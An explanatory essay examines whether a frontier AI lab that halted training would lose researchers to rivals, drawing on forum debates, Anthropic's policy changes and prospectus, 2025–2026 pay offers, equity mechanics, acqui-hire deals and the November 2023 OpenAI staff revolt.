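# Would researchers leave an AI lab that halted frontier training?

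## The argument that a halt would cost a lab its researchers

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some people inside and outside these companies hold that a lab should stop training more capable models when it cannot make them safe, and Anthropic for a time promised to do so. One objection is that if a single lab stopped, its researchers would leave for companies that were still building such models, which would weaken the lab and strengthen its rivals. Some people conclude that stopping would do any lab too much harm to be a workable option.

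### Training runs and the people who do them

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. In the first stage, pre-training, many thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text and other data well. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored highly. In a frontier run, the developers expect the new model to match or beat the best existing ones.

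In a frontier training run, some people select and clean data, some test ideas on small models to forecast what will work at full size, and others keep the chips running together or write the tasks for reinforcement learning. Capabilities researchers work to make models more capable, while safety researchers work to make them controllable, honest or hard to misuse. The two kinds of work overlap in practice, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

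Few people have done this work at the largest scale. Aaron Sines, who runs AI recruitment at the staffing firm Razoroo, estimates that 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, can both develop a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that many products are built on) and bring it into use. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported his estimate in *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전*, an article on the competition for AI staff. Sines means people who have built and trained such models at companies like OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, a wider group than those who have led a training run. His number is best taken as an order of magnitude, because the article gives no method for it and, as a recruiter, he has a business interest in scarcity.

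The argument concerns the loss of only a minority of a lab's employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so one lab employs more people than Sines counts in the whole world. Segye Ilbo explains that the experience is hard to acquire because much of it consists of knowing which data a team threw away, which experiments failed to improve the model and what to change next time, and papers and code do not fully convey that. The relevant teams can be very small. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that research at this level needs the smallest group able to hold the whole system in its head, and Apple's core foundation-model team had only 50 to 60 members.

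### What counts as a halt

A halt is a lab's decision to stop training more capable models, for a set time or until a condition is met. Halts can affect staff very differently. A lab may stop one run because the model being trained has behaved badly, and move the people on it to other work. It may stop a whole type of training, as OpenAI did when it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks ("OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", Axios, August 2026). Or it may stop every run that would produce a model more capable than its current best.

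Even after that last decision, a lab could continue much of its work. In the discussion of the forum post *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab*, one contributor proposed that a lab could stop research towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and still develop narrow systems, such as those that predict how proteins fold, or build better products on existing models. A lab might also forbid large training runs but allow small experiments. Its capabilities researchers would then have less reason to leave, although the halt would also stop less of the lab's research.

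A researcher who resigns usually gives up unvested equity, meaning shares or options that an employee forfeits by leaving before a set date, and then needs months to learn another lab's code and find a place in its plans. Avoiding a two-week halt in training would hardly justify those losses, but avoiding a two-year halt might. Nobody knows in advance how long a halt will last, so researchers decide based on how long they expect it to last. If a lab announces a six-month halt but its staff think the date will slip, they will behave as though the halt were open-ended. The length of a halt "until the safeguards are ready" is especially hard to judge, because nobody can predict when research will succeed.

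Finally, a halt can be unilateral, with one lab stopping while the others continue, or coordinated, with several leading labs stopping at once. Coordination leaves researchers who want to train larger models with fewer places to go, though any capable lab outside the agreement could still make them offers. The argument that a lab would lose its researchers by halting is strongest when the halt is unilateral, covers all frontier training, and has no believable end.

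### Talent flight, ordinary departures and layoffs

People leave every lab every year, even without a halt. Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a given period, and excess attrition is the departures beyond those that would have happened anyway. For example, if a lab with 200 capabilities researchers would normally lose 10 of them in six months but loses 25 during a six-month halt, the excess is 15.

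Whether those 15 amount to talent flight depends on who they are. Talent flight is excess attrition that damages the lab because of how many people leave and how hard they are to replace. Losing three people who together understand how the lab's pre-training works might qualify, even if losing 15 recent hires spread over many teams might not.

A halt could lead to layoffs by leaving some people with nothing to do, and a dismissed researcher can take knowledge to a rival as easily as one who resigns. But layoffs are not evidence that halts make people want to leave, and a lab with enough money can choose not to lay anyone off. A halt may also deter people who would otherwise have joined. A count of departures leaves them out, though the lab is just as short of researchers.

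### The argument set out as premises

Six claims, taken together, support the objection.

1. Rivals would hire the researchers on good terms.
2. A halt would make many of the researchers want to go.
3. Staff whom the lab kept or gained because of the halt would not make up for those it lost.
4. The loss would damage the lab beyond the halt itself.
5. The leavers would speed up rivals and so undo part of the halt's safety purpose.
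6. The lab could not prevent this at a cost it could bear.

If the argument is right, a halt would harm a lab more than the delay alone would, and promises to halt would be less credible because outsiders can see that the lab has an extra reason to break them.

The premises must be true for a halt to actually hurt a lab more, but promises to halt would lose credibility even if the lab's leaders only believed the premises. Leaders who greatly overestimated how many researchers would leave would still avoid halting, so they would never find out that they were wrong.

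The premises can also be true to different degrees. With a modest net loss of researchers, a halt would set a lab back somewhat more than the delay alone would, and the conclusion claims no more than that. This is easily confused with the stronger claim that staff loss is a reason never to halt, which holds only if the loss outweighs whatever danger made the lab consider halting.

The harm that departures do to the lab can also differ from the help they give its rivals. Researchers who retire or move to a university hurt the lab without speeding up anyone else, while a rival may gain a good deal from someone the old lab could spare. A company that cared only about its market position would worry about the damage to itself. One that halted for safety ought to worry more about the boost to rivals, since that affects whether the halt does any good.

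The scarcity of people who can do the work seems to support every step of the argument, because it makes rivals bid harder and each departure hurt more. But if Zuckerberg is right that the best teams are small, a rival has room for only some of the researchers who might leave a halted lab. The most sought-after would get good offers, and their colleagues would get ordinary ones or none.

An open letter more directly challenges the claim that many would want to leave. Some 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed it to call for the ability to pace frontier development, as thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Employees who want the option of slowing down would not obviously leave a lab that used it. Still, supporting an industry-wide ability to slow down is much easier than staying at a lab that has stopped alone, and the signature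 count does not separate capabilities researchers from other employees.

### An early statement and the replies to it

The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* set out much of this argument after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It discusses conditional pause commitments, in which a lab publicly promises to stop if a stated danger appears before safeguards against it exist. The author admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how labs govern themselves and assumes that they have basically no plan for carrying out such a promise.

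The argument starts from the disruption a sudden halt would cause inside the company. Senior people would have to change roles, some employees would have little to do, and many would go through stressful weeks or months. If the halt happened overnight, the author would not be surprised by a backlash as large as the one at OpenAI, where staff threatened to leave together after Altman's dismissal. The author thinks employees across the industry learned from that episode that they can threaten to join competitors as a group when they dislike a decision. The episode is the post's only evidence. It shows that staff can credibly make such a threat, but not that a halt would provoke one, since OpenAI's employees were protesting the removal of a leader, not a halt to their research.

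According to the post, the employees who matter most are those who push capabilities forward. They tend to have the highest status and the longest records at the company, so they are well placed to rally the rest. They also have inside information and rare skills that would speed up a competitor. A lab that expects to lose them therefore has a strong incentive not to pause, and labs that do pause will steadily lose people to labs that do not. If this is right, researchers would gather over time at the companies least willing to stop.

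Losing researchers also puts people outside the lab at risk, because those who join a lab that is behind help it reach dangerous capabilities. Any lab that gets that far may fail to trigger its own stop, so the fewer that do, the better. The author also worries about people who stay at the lab and break its pause commitment, which would not show up in a count of resignations.

The post argues for preparing a halt in advance. It recommends early warning, other work and long paid leave, among other measures, and so rejects the premise that preventing departures would cost too much. It does not address whether a halt might attract people, so it leaves the offsetting gains in the third premise unexamined.

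One commenter added a motive that the post had left out, pointing out that labs pay their people partly in shares of future profits, which would lose much of their value if the company stopped capabilities work. *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab* proposes that a lab tell every new employee that it plans to pause one day and that their equity "might tank" when it does. Such a fall would make staying less rewarding. It would also shrink the unvested equity that researchers give up by leaving, which is one of the main things that would otherwise keep them at the lab.

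In another exchange, about how disruptive a halt would be, the author thought that large companies rarely switch what they work on within days or weeks unless circumstances force them to, as in the first months of COVID. A commenter answered that software companies reorganise all the time. The commenter argued that people who keep servers running or clean data need not care much what the servers and data are for, and that the change would be largest for a relatively small number of researchers, who probably already have safety projects in mind. If that is correct, the risk of departures is concentrated in a few people whom a lab could identify and talk to before a halt.

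One commenter guessed that fewer than a few thousand people had ever had the chance to experiment on large clusters of chips, which is not far from Sines's figure. But the commenter expected the shortage to last only until tens of thousands of newcomers learned the work, or AI systems took over AI research and computing power replaced human skill. The commenter was arguing that a pause by private companies would fail because rivals could carry on without the halted lab's people. This also weakens the staff argument, because if rivals can manage without those researchers, gaining them speeds the rivals up less. The point is stronger now than when the commenter made it, since Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the company's business plan.

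Governments might intervene. One commenter predicted that states would nationalise the labs and forbid researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else, which would stop rivals from hiring them. They also expected governments to refuse any pause and press ahead for military reasons. Another commenter thought that the United States or Britain might seek a global pause if it got close to AGI first.

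### What labs have said themselves

Anthropic has written more about halts than most labs, so its documents are a good place to check how far a lab's own statements support the argument. A reply to the forum post, evidently from an Anthropic employee, quoted the version then in force of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In it, Anthropic committed to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". The quoted passage also covered security work and partners' continued access to existing models, but it did not mention employees. The person replying expected a pause to be stressful, but "for reasons upstream of the conditional pause", meaning that the danger behind the decision would weigh on people more than the decision itself.

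In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Semafor (February 2026), in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition does not mention staff. Departures could affect whether it is met, because researchers who leave may take some of the lead with them, but this is an inference made in the staff argument and not part of the condition. Four months later Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

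The company's prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), comes closer. Filed on 26 October 2026, it is the document that an American company must publish before selling shares to the public, and it has to describe the risks to investors. Both halves of the staff argument appear among those risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* lists the possible failure to retain key staff among the mundane ones. The company also conceded that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The quoted sentence concerns capability and competitors, and does not link slower gains to researchers leaving.

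According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on Reuters' reading of an earlier draft, safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. This suggests that the two kinds of work draw partly on the same people. If so, a halt would free some of them for safety research, provided they were willing to do it. The draft also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive.

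None of this is strong evidence about what researchers would do. Companies routinely warn investors that they may lose key employees, and Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly boilerplate. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and that it sees any measure beyond outside evaluators as a matter for the whole industry. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders already reject a unilateral halt, where the argument about losing researchers is strongest, and fear of losing them may be only one of their reasons.

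## What rival labs pay for researchers

Rival labs would probably make offers to researchers at a halted lab, since labs paid heavily for some researchers between 2024 and 2026. The best-known sums are a poor guide to what most researchers would be offered, because many are based on rumour or a competitor's claims, and few people received offers that large.

### Before Meta's hiring push

By the spring of 2025, some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). When OpenAI employees considered joining Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, OpenAI made counter-offers that reportedly reached more than $2 million in retention bonuses, plus $20 million or more in additional equity. To keep researchers, Google DeepMind relied partly on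 contracts that reportedly barred some of them from working for rival firms for six to twelve months after leaving, while paying their full salary.

No lab had halted frontier training when OpenAI made those counter-offers, so they give an idea of what it cost to keep a valued researcher at a lab that was still growing.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began personally contacting researchers to recruit them for a new Meta group that would work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Many of the people he wanted worked at OpenAI. Alexandr Wang, who had come to Meta through its investment in the data company Scale AI, would lead the group.

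Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and yearly pay above that. Segye Ilbo reported that people on Meta's side said he was exaggerating by presenting the sum as normal terms. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, said he had received no such bonus, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had. Stone described the figure as the total of several kinds of pay, according to an analysis of AI salaries, *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta's offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value that such people create for a company.

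Stone and Mann could both be right, because a package can total $100 million over several years without a signing bonus anywhere near that size. A signing bonus is cash up front, while shares arrive over years and may fall in price, so the difference matters to someone deciding whether to leave. Altman also had an interest in the larger figure, since it suggested that people who left OpenAI did so only for money.

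In July Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's foundation-model team, more than $200 million over several years. That was far more than Apple paid any of its top executives except Tim Cook, its chief executive. Pang accepted the offer. Segye Ilbo reported the sum without confirmation from Pang or Meta.

The largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, who worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Press reports in 2025 described a Meta offer of more than $1 billion over six years, according to Dünya's *Zuckerberg’in peşinden koştuğu yapay zekâ yıldızı Meta’dan ayrılıyor*, but Meta said the published figures were wrong. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in 杨 (2026), *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, put the maximum at $1.5 billion, which assumed the highest possible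 bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's shares.

Tulloch turned the offer down. He joined Meta some months later for pay that neither side disclosed, but the Israeli news site Ynet wrote that Meta had recruited him with a $1.5 billion package. Errors like this one can make researchers and executives think labs pay more than they do.

*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), published on 9 September 2026, reported that Tulloch had stayed about 11 months and had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and assistant. He gave no public reason for leaving and did not name his next employer. If the terms he finally accepted also ran for six years, he probably gave up most of the money. A very large package did not keep him for long at a lab that was still training frontier models.

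### How other labs responded

OpenAI raised its pay offers to compete with Meta's. After the press began reporting moves to Meta on 25 June, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a message that it felt as if someone had broken into the company's home and stolen something. He said that he, Altman and other leaders were talking day and night with employees who had offers from Meta, and that they were adjusting pay. Altman had said in mid-June that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, but he said this before the reports began, so it does not cover the researchers whose departures emerged later that month.

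High pay at OpenAI extended well beyond the people Meta approached. Its roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of financial documents summarised in Antena 3's *Câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. The newspaper found that this was 34 times the average stock pay at 18 other technology companies in the year before each went public. The figure is firmer than any of the individual offers because it comes from financial documents. But it is a mean, so a few huge grants could raise it well above what a typical researcher received.

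Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers to individuals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that an employee whom Zuckerberg happened to pick should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He said that Meta was trying "to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to Anthropic's mission. Amodei said several employees would not even speak to Zuckerberg, but at least two engineers reportedly left for Meta (Jackson, 2025, *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*).

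Anthropic's staff had a financial reason to stay, as well as the company's mission. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, nearly sixteen times as much. Employees who turned Meta down kept shares in a company whose value was multiplying, and a halt would put that growth in doubt. It is unclear how much of their loyalty would survive without it, so the episode doesn't show that a halted lab with a strong mission could keep its researchers without competing on pay.

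### Offers in the second half of 2026

Senior people kept changing labs in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines and reportedly returned to OpenAI. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left OpenAI in August, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta. Neither Axios nor 杨 reported pay figures for these moves.

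Researchers told Axios that besides pay, they cared about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A lab that had stopped frontier training would have less of each to offer its capabilities researchers, even if it matched a rival's pay. Some researchers also wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before either company went public.

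A source told Axios that Amodei has worried new recruits might come to Anthropic for the money. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that by December he was asking new hires to explain their decision to the rival companies they had turned down.

### How a researcher's pay is built

Salary and bonuses are paid in cash, but most of the value in the largest packages is equity. The company promises a number of shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments, often over four years. Someone who leaves after one year of a four-year schedule with equal instalments keeps a quarter of the shares and forfeits the rest.

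Some companies instead grant options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set on the day of the grant. An option is worth roughly the current share price minus the set price.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market, so companies arrange tender offers, in which staff sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic let current and former employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share sales have been larger.

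After an initial public offering (IPO), a lock-up usually stops insiders from selling their shares for three to six months. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 under looser terms. Staff could sell 10% of their holding on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number of shares, price and date of a sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must do so 60 days ahead. The lock-up continues to release insiders' shares in stages until after the results for the second quarter of 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

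### What a halt would do to each part

A halt need not touch salaries while the lab has cash. Bonuses could suffer if the lab ties them to launching models.

Equity is more exposed to a halt. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive customer usage and revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, reads the company as also claiming that it will lose to rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself. If investors believe both claims, a long unilateral halt should lower the share price considerably, but no lab's experience shows by how much.

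If a public company announced a halt, its share price would move within minutes. Staff at a private company might not learn the new value of their shares until the next funding round or tender offer, and a halt could postpone both. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, its staff depend mainly on tender offers to turn shares into cash.

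Options would lose a larger percentage of their value than shares. Suppose an employee can buy shares at $60 when they are worth $100, a gain of $40 per share. If the share price falls 40%, to $60, the gain disappears. An employee who joined early and can buy at $1 would see the gain drop from $99 to $59, or only about 40%.

Recent recruits would therefore lose the largest share of their holdings. An Anthropic employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once it vested, according to a New York Times estimate that Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. A 40% fall would still leave around $40 million. But the same fall would take Anthropic from its $1.5 trillion IPO valuation to $900 billion, below its May 2026 valuation. Options priced at the May valuation would then have no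 immediate value, ignoring the effect of newly issued shares.

### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher at a publicly traded lab has $8 million in unvested shares, half due in one year and half in two. The lab announces a halt and its share price drops by 40%, so her unvested shares are now worth $4.8 million. A rival then offers to replace what she would forfeit by leaving. Her gain depends on whether the rival replaces the original $8 million or the current $4.8 million.

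| Rival's offer | Unvested shares if she stays | Shares from rival | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt, full replacement | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | none |
| After the halt, replacement at the new price | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | none |
| After the halt, replacement at the old price | $4.8 million | $8.0 million | $3.2 million |

Before the lab announced the halt, the rival had to spend $8 million to cover her loss. Afterwards it needs to spend only $4.8 million. If it still spends $8 million, she gains the $3.2 million difference.

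Her vested shares do not count in this calculation. They have fallen in value too, but she owns them wherever she works, so leaving does not recover the loss. This weakens the common idea that a fall in the share price makes people leave.

Her gain from leaving also depends on whether she expects the share price to recover. If she sees an even chance that it will recover fully before her shares vest, and otherwise expects it to stay where it is, the shares are worth $6.4 million to her (half of $8 million plus half of $4.8 million), and an $8 million offer gains her $1.6 million. She would be more hopeful of a recovery if the halt had a believable end, and would gradually lose that hope if it were open-ended.

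The offer that looks better can pay less at first. If the rival spreads its $8 million evenly over four years, she would receive $2 million a year. If she stays, she would receive $2.4 million in each of the next two years, assuming that the price does not change again. From the third year, the rival's grant would still be paying out, while her pay at her current lab would depend on whether it had given her new shares.

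She would also be swapping one risky holding for another. Anthropic's shares reached $115 on their first day of trading but closed at $97.17, about 15% lower, even though the company had not halted training. The day before, eight of the ten largest American listings had closed below their offer price, according to figures quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

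### Who would get a better offer

In the example, a rival is willing to replace the researcher's $8 million, but far fewer people would get such an offer than the headlines suggest. A recruiter quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* put pay for senior AI roles at $300,000 to $650,000 a year in early 2026. In 2025, Microsoft reportedly offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 and nearly $2 million in stock on joining. The average OpenAI employee received more in stock alone that year than the total pay in the recruiter's range. Many people at frontier labs would therefore take a pay cut if they left for an ordinary AI job, so a better offer would usually have to come from another frontier lab or one of the few other companies able to match frontier pay.

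In China, reported pay falls steeply below the top. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes a few people in each model team with yearly packages above 100 million yuan, and 10 to 20 at each large company with more than 10 million. Most researchers who train models get 2 to 3 million. Top pay in China is also uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the best packages at 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, a fifth of Wallstreetcn's figure. Both articles rely heavily on recruiters, who see the offers but also profit when pay rises.

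A halt could also reduce demand for researchers. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies pay a premium for whoever can relieve their tightest bottleneck, and that they base it on what they would lose if a competitor hired that person. The premium shifts when the bottleneck does, and it lasts only while companies have cash to spend. If this is correct, a unilateral halt might slightly lower bids because the halted lab would stop recruiting for frontier training, but the remaining rivals would still fear losing researchers to each other. A coordinated halt would remove much of that fear and therefore the premium.

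There are already signs that demand for researchers can narrow. A Chinese recruiter told Tech Planet, as reported by ChinaTechNews, that only about a dozen companies in the country could still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. Meta, the most aggressive bidder of 2025, laid off 10% of its workforce during its 2026 reorganisation around AI, according to The Straits Times' *Meta head of product for ‘AI for work’ transformation leaving company*. Those cuts ran across the company, and they show that a large employer can spend heavily on AI while cutting many other jobs, not that Meta wanted fewer frontier researchers.

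Researchers might leave a halted lab even if the job market were shrinking. Some researchers told Axios that they expect AI systems to take over more of their work and weaken their bargaining power. Anyone who believes that has a reason to accept an offer now, because it might be gone by the end of a two-year halt.

A coming IPO, by contrast, gives employees a reason to stay. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* reports that Andrew Benson, founder of the share-tracking company Hill.com, attributed Anthropic's low number of departures partly to employees knowing what they would give up. The main reason to stay is unvested equity. Anthropic's lock-up also covers former employees, so neither leaving nor staying lets anyone sell sooner. Options can add a reason to stay before a listing, because at many start-ups employees who leave must soon buy their shares or lose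 them, and they have no public market where they could sell some to cover the cost.

The effect weakens once staff can sell their shares. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites a Hill.com estimate that nearly 600 Anthropic employees held shares worth more than $100 million after the IPO and about 5,100 held more than $1 million. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published the day trading began, raised the possibility that many would leave. For someone with $100 million, the $3.2 million gain in the example is about 3% of what they already own. Pay alone would give such a person little reason to join a rival during a halt, but pay would also do less to keep them from leaving for other reasons.

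Some people give up equity even when they are far from a payout of that size. According to Ynet, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of the race between labs, two months before his shares were due to vest. Anthropic was still training new models when he left.

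## When whole teams leave together

A rival can recruit several of a halted lab's researchers at once. Large technology companies have hired most of a start-up's technical staff in a single deal, and researchers sometimes follow a colleague to a new employer without any deal. Losing a group together hurts a lab more than losing the same number of people separately, because the people who could have covered for a departing colleague leave too.

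### How an acqui-hire works

An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. Buyers once used such deals to salvage failed start-ups. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With "acqui-hiring" In The Tech Sector* explains that global technology companies now make acqui-hires worth billions, usually without buying the start-up.

The buyer first agrees to pay the start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so the start-up can still license it to others. Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the sum at $650 million. Press reports at the time said that about $30 million of it paid for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring.

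The buyer also offers jobs to the founders and the staff it wants. Anyone who accepts resigns and signs a new contract. The start-up can then use the fee to pay its investors, who would otherwise hold shares in a company that had lost its best people. The start-up keeps its name, its technology and the staff who got no offer or turned one down.

These deals require the start-up's consent. Its founders usually want to go, and its investors want their money back. A large frontier lab that had halted for safety would have little reason to sell a licence to a rival and let its researchers move there. A small lab might do so if its investors lost patience with the halt.

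### Why buyers prefer it to a merger

In the United States, companies must notify the government of most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million and normally wait 30 days before completing them. According to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026), the office that runs this system does not count a non-exclusive licence as an asset, whatever its price, and the rules do not cover hiring. A buyer that licenses a start-up's technology and hires its team can therefore put the team to work almost immediately, without taking on the start-up's debts, unwanted products or remaining staff.

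Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took a broader view of the Inflection deal. Its *Summary of phase 1 decision* found that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team, and that acquiring a team with relevant know-how could count as a merger even without other assets. The CMA still cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection had few users and its rivals did not see it as much of a threat. The staff had by then been at Microsoft for more than five months.

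American officials became more critical in 2026. In *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, Koenig (2026) reported that the top antitrust official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) thought the deals seemed designed solely to avoid merger reporting. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, worried that companies might hire people mainly to keep them from rivals. If some do, a halted lab's researchers could get offers even from companies with no urgent work for them.

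The Justice Department is investigating a $20 billion deal between Nvidia and Groq, which makes chips for running AI models. The department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, according to sources cited in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*.

Lawyers disagree about how strictly regulators should treat these deals. Fridman (2026) argues that regulators should treat them as purchases of assets, which would bring them under the notification rules. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and antitrust* considers the concern misplaced. Even the stricter approach would give a halted lab little protection, because it is aimed at buyers who take the core of a business. A rival that hired eight people from a lab of several thousand would probably fall outside it.

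### The main deals

The table gives the best-known deals. Some of the sums come from press reports that the companies have not confirmed.

| Buyer and company | Date | Sum | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | March 2024 | $650 million | Almost all of the team, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Not disclosed | Chief executive David Luan, other co-founders and part of the team |
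| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had earlier left Google, and some researchers |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% of the company | Co-founder Alexandr Wang and some staff |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Chief executive Jonathan Ross and most engineers |
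| Meta and Dreamer | Early 2026 | – | Founders and team |
| Meta and Virtue AI | June 2026 | Not disclosed | Founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other staff |

Meta's deal with Scale AI differs from the others because Meta bought shares, taking just under half of the company. Scale AI stayed formally independent.

The prices of deals that move whole teams are a poor guide to what a rival would pay for a halted lab's staff, because they also cover technology and investors' claims. No public figures show how much went to each.

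Hiring a team together does not guarantee that it will stay. Meta brought in the staff of Virtue AI, which tested AI systems for security weaknesses, to work on safety, and let them go about four months later. A Meta spokesman blamed clashing work styles (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). According to People Matters, two of the founders were to report to one executive and the third to the head of a different laboratory, so Meta had split the leadership from the start. Google kept Shazeer for about two years before he left for OpenAI.

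### What became of the companies left behind

Inflection appointed new leaders and changed direction, while Microsoft took over its original mission, according to Fridman. Character.AI kept its popular chatbot service but relied more on models others had built. Both companies survived by giving up much of the work their departed staff had done.

Scale AI struggled partly because Google and OpenAI, two of its customers, reportedly pulled back once a competitor owned half of it. It laid off about 14% of its employees a month after the deal. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, lasted only days as an independent company before another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained.

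Groq has done better. The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* reports that Groq's cloud business continued after most of its engineers had left. Customers could keep using the existing service, and in August 2026 Groq announced that it was raising $350 million.

Like Groq, a halted frontier lab would have products to sell, and it would not immediately need people to train a successor model. Losing a team would hurt most when the lab wanted to start training again.

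### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

The largest threat of a group departure from a frontier lab began with the firing of its chief executive rather than a rival's offer. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed.

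Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend. Late on Sunday, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power.

On Monday, employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they said, they might leave for the new group at Microsoft. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had a position for every OpenAI employee. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, then publicly promised to match their pay. More than 500 people had signed by Monday morning, and the total soon passed 700 out of about 770. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the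 dismissal, also signed and said he regretted his part in it.

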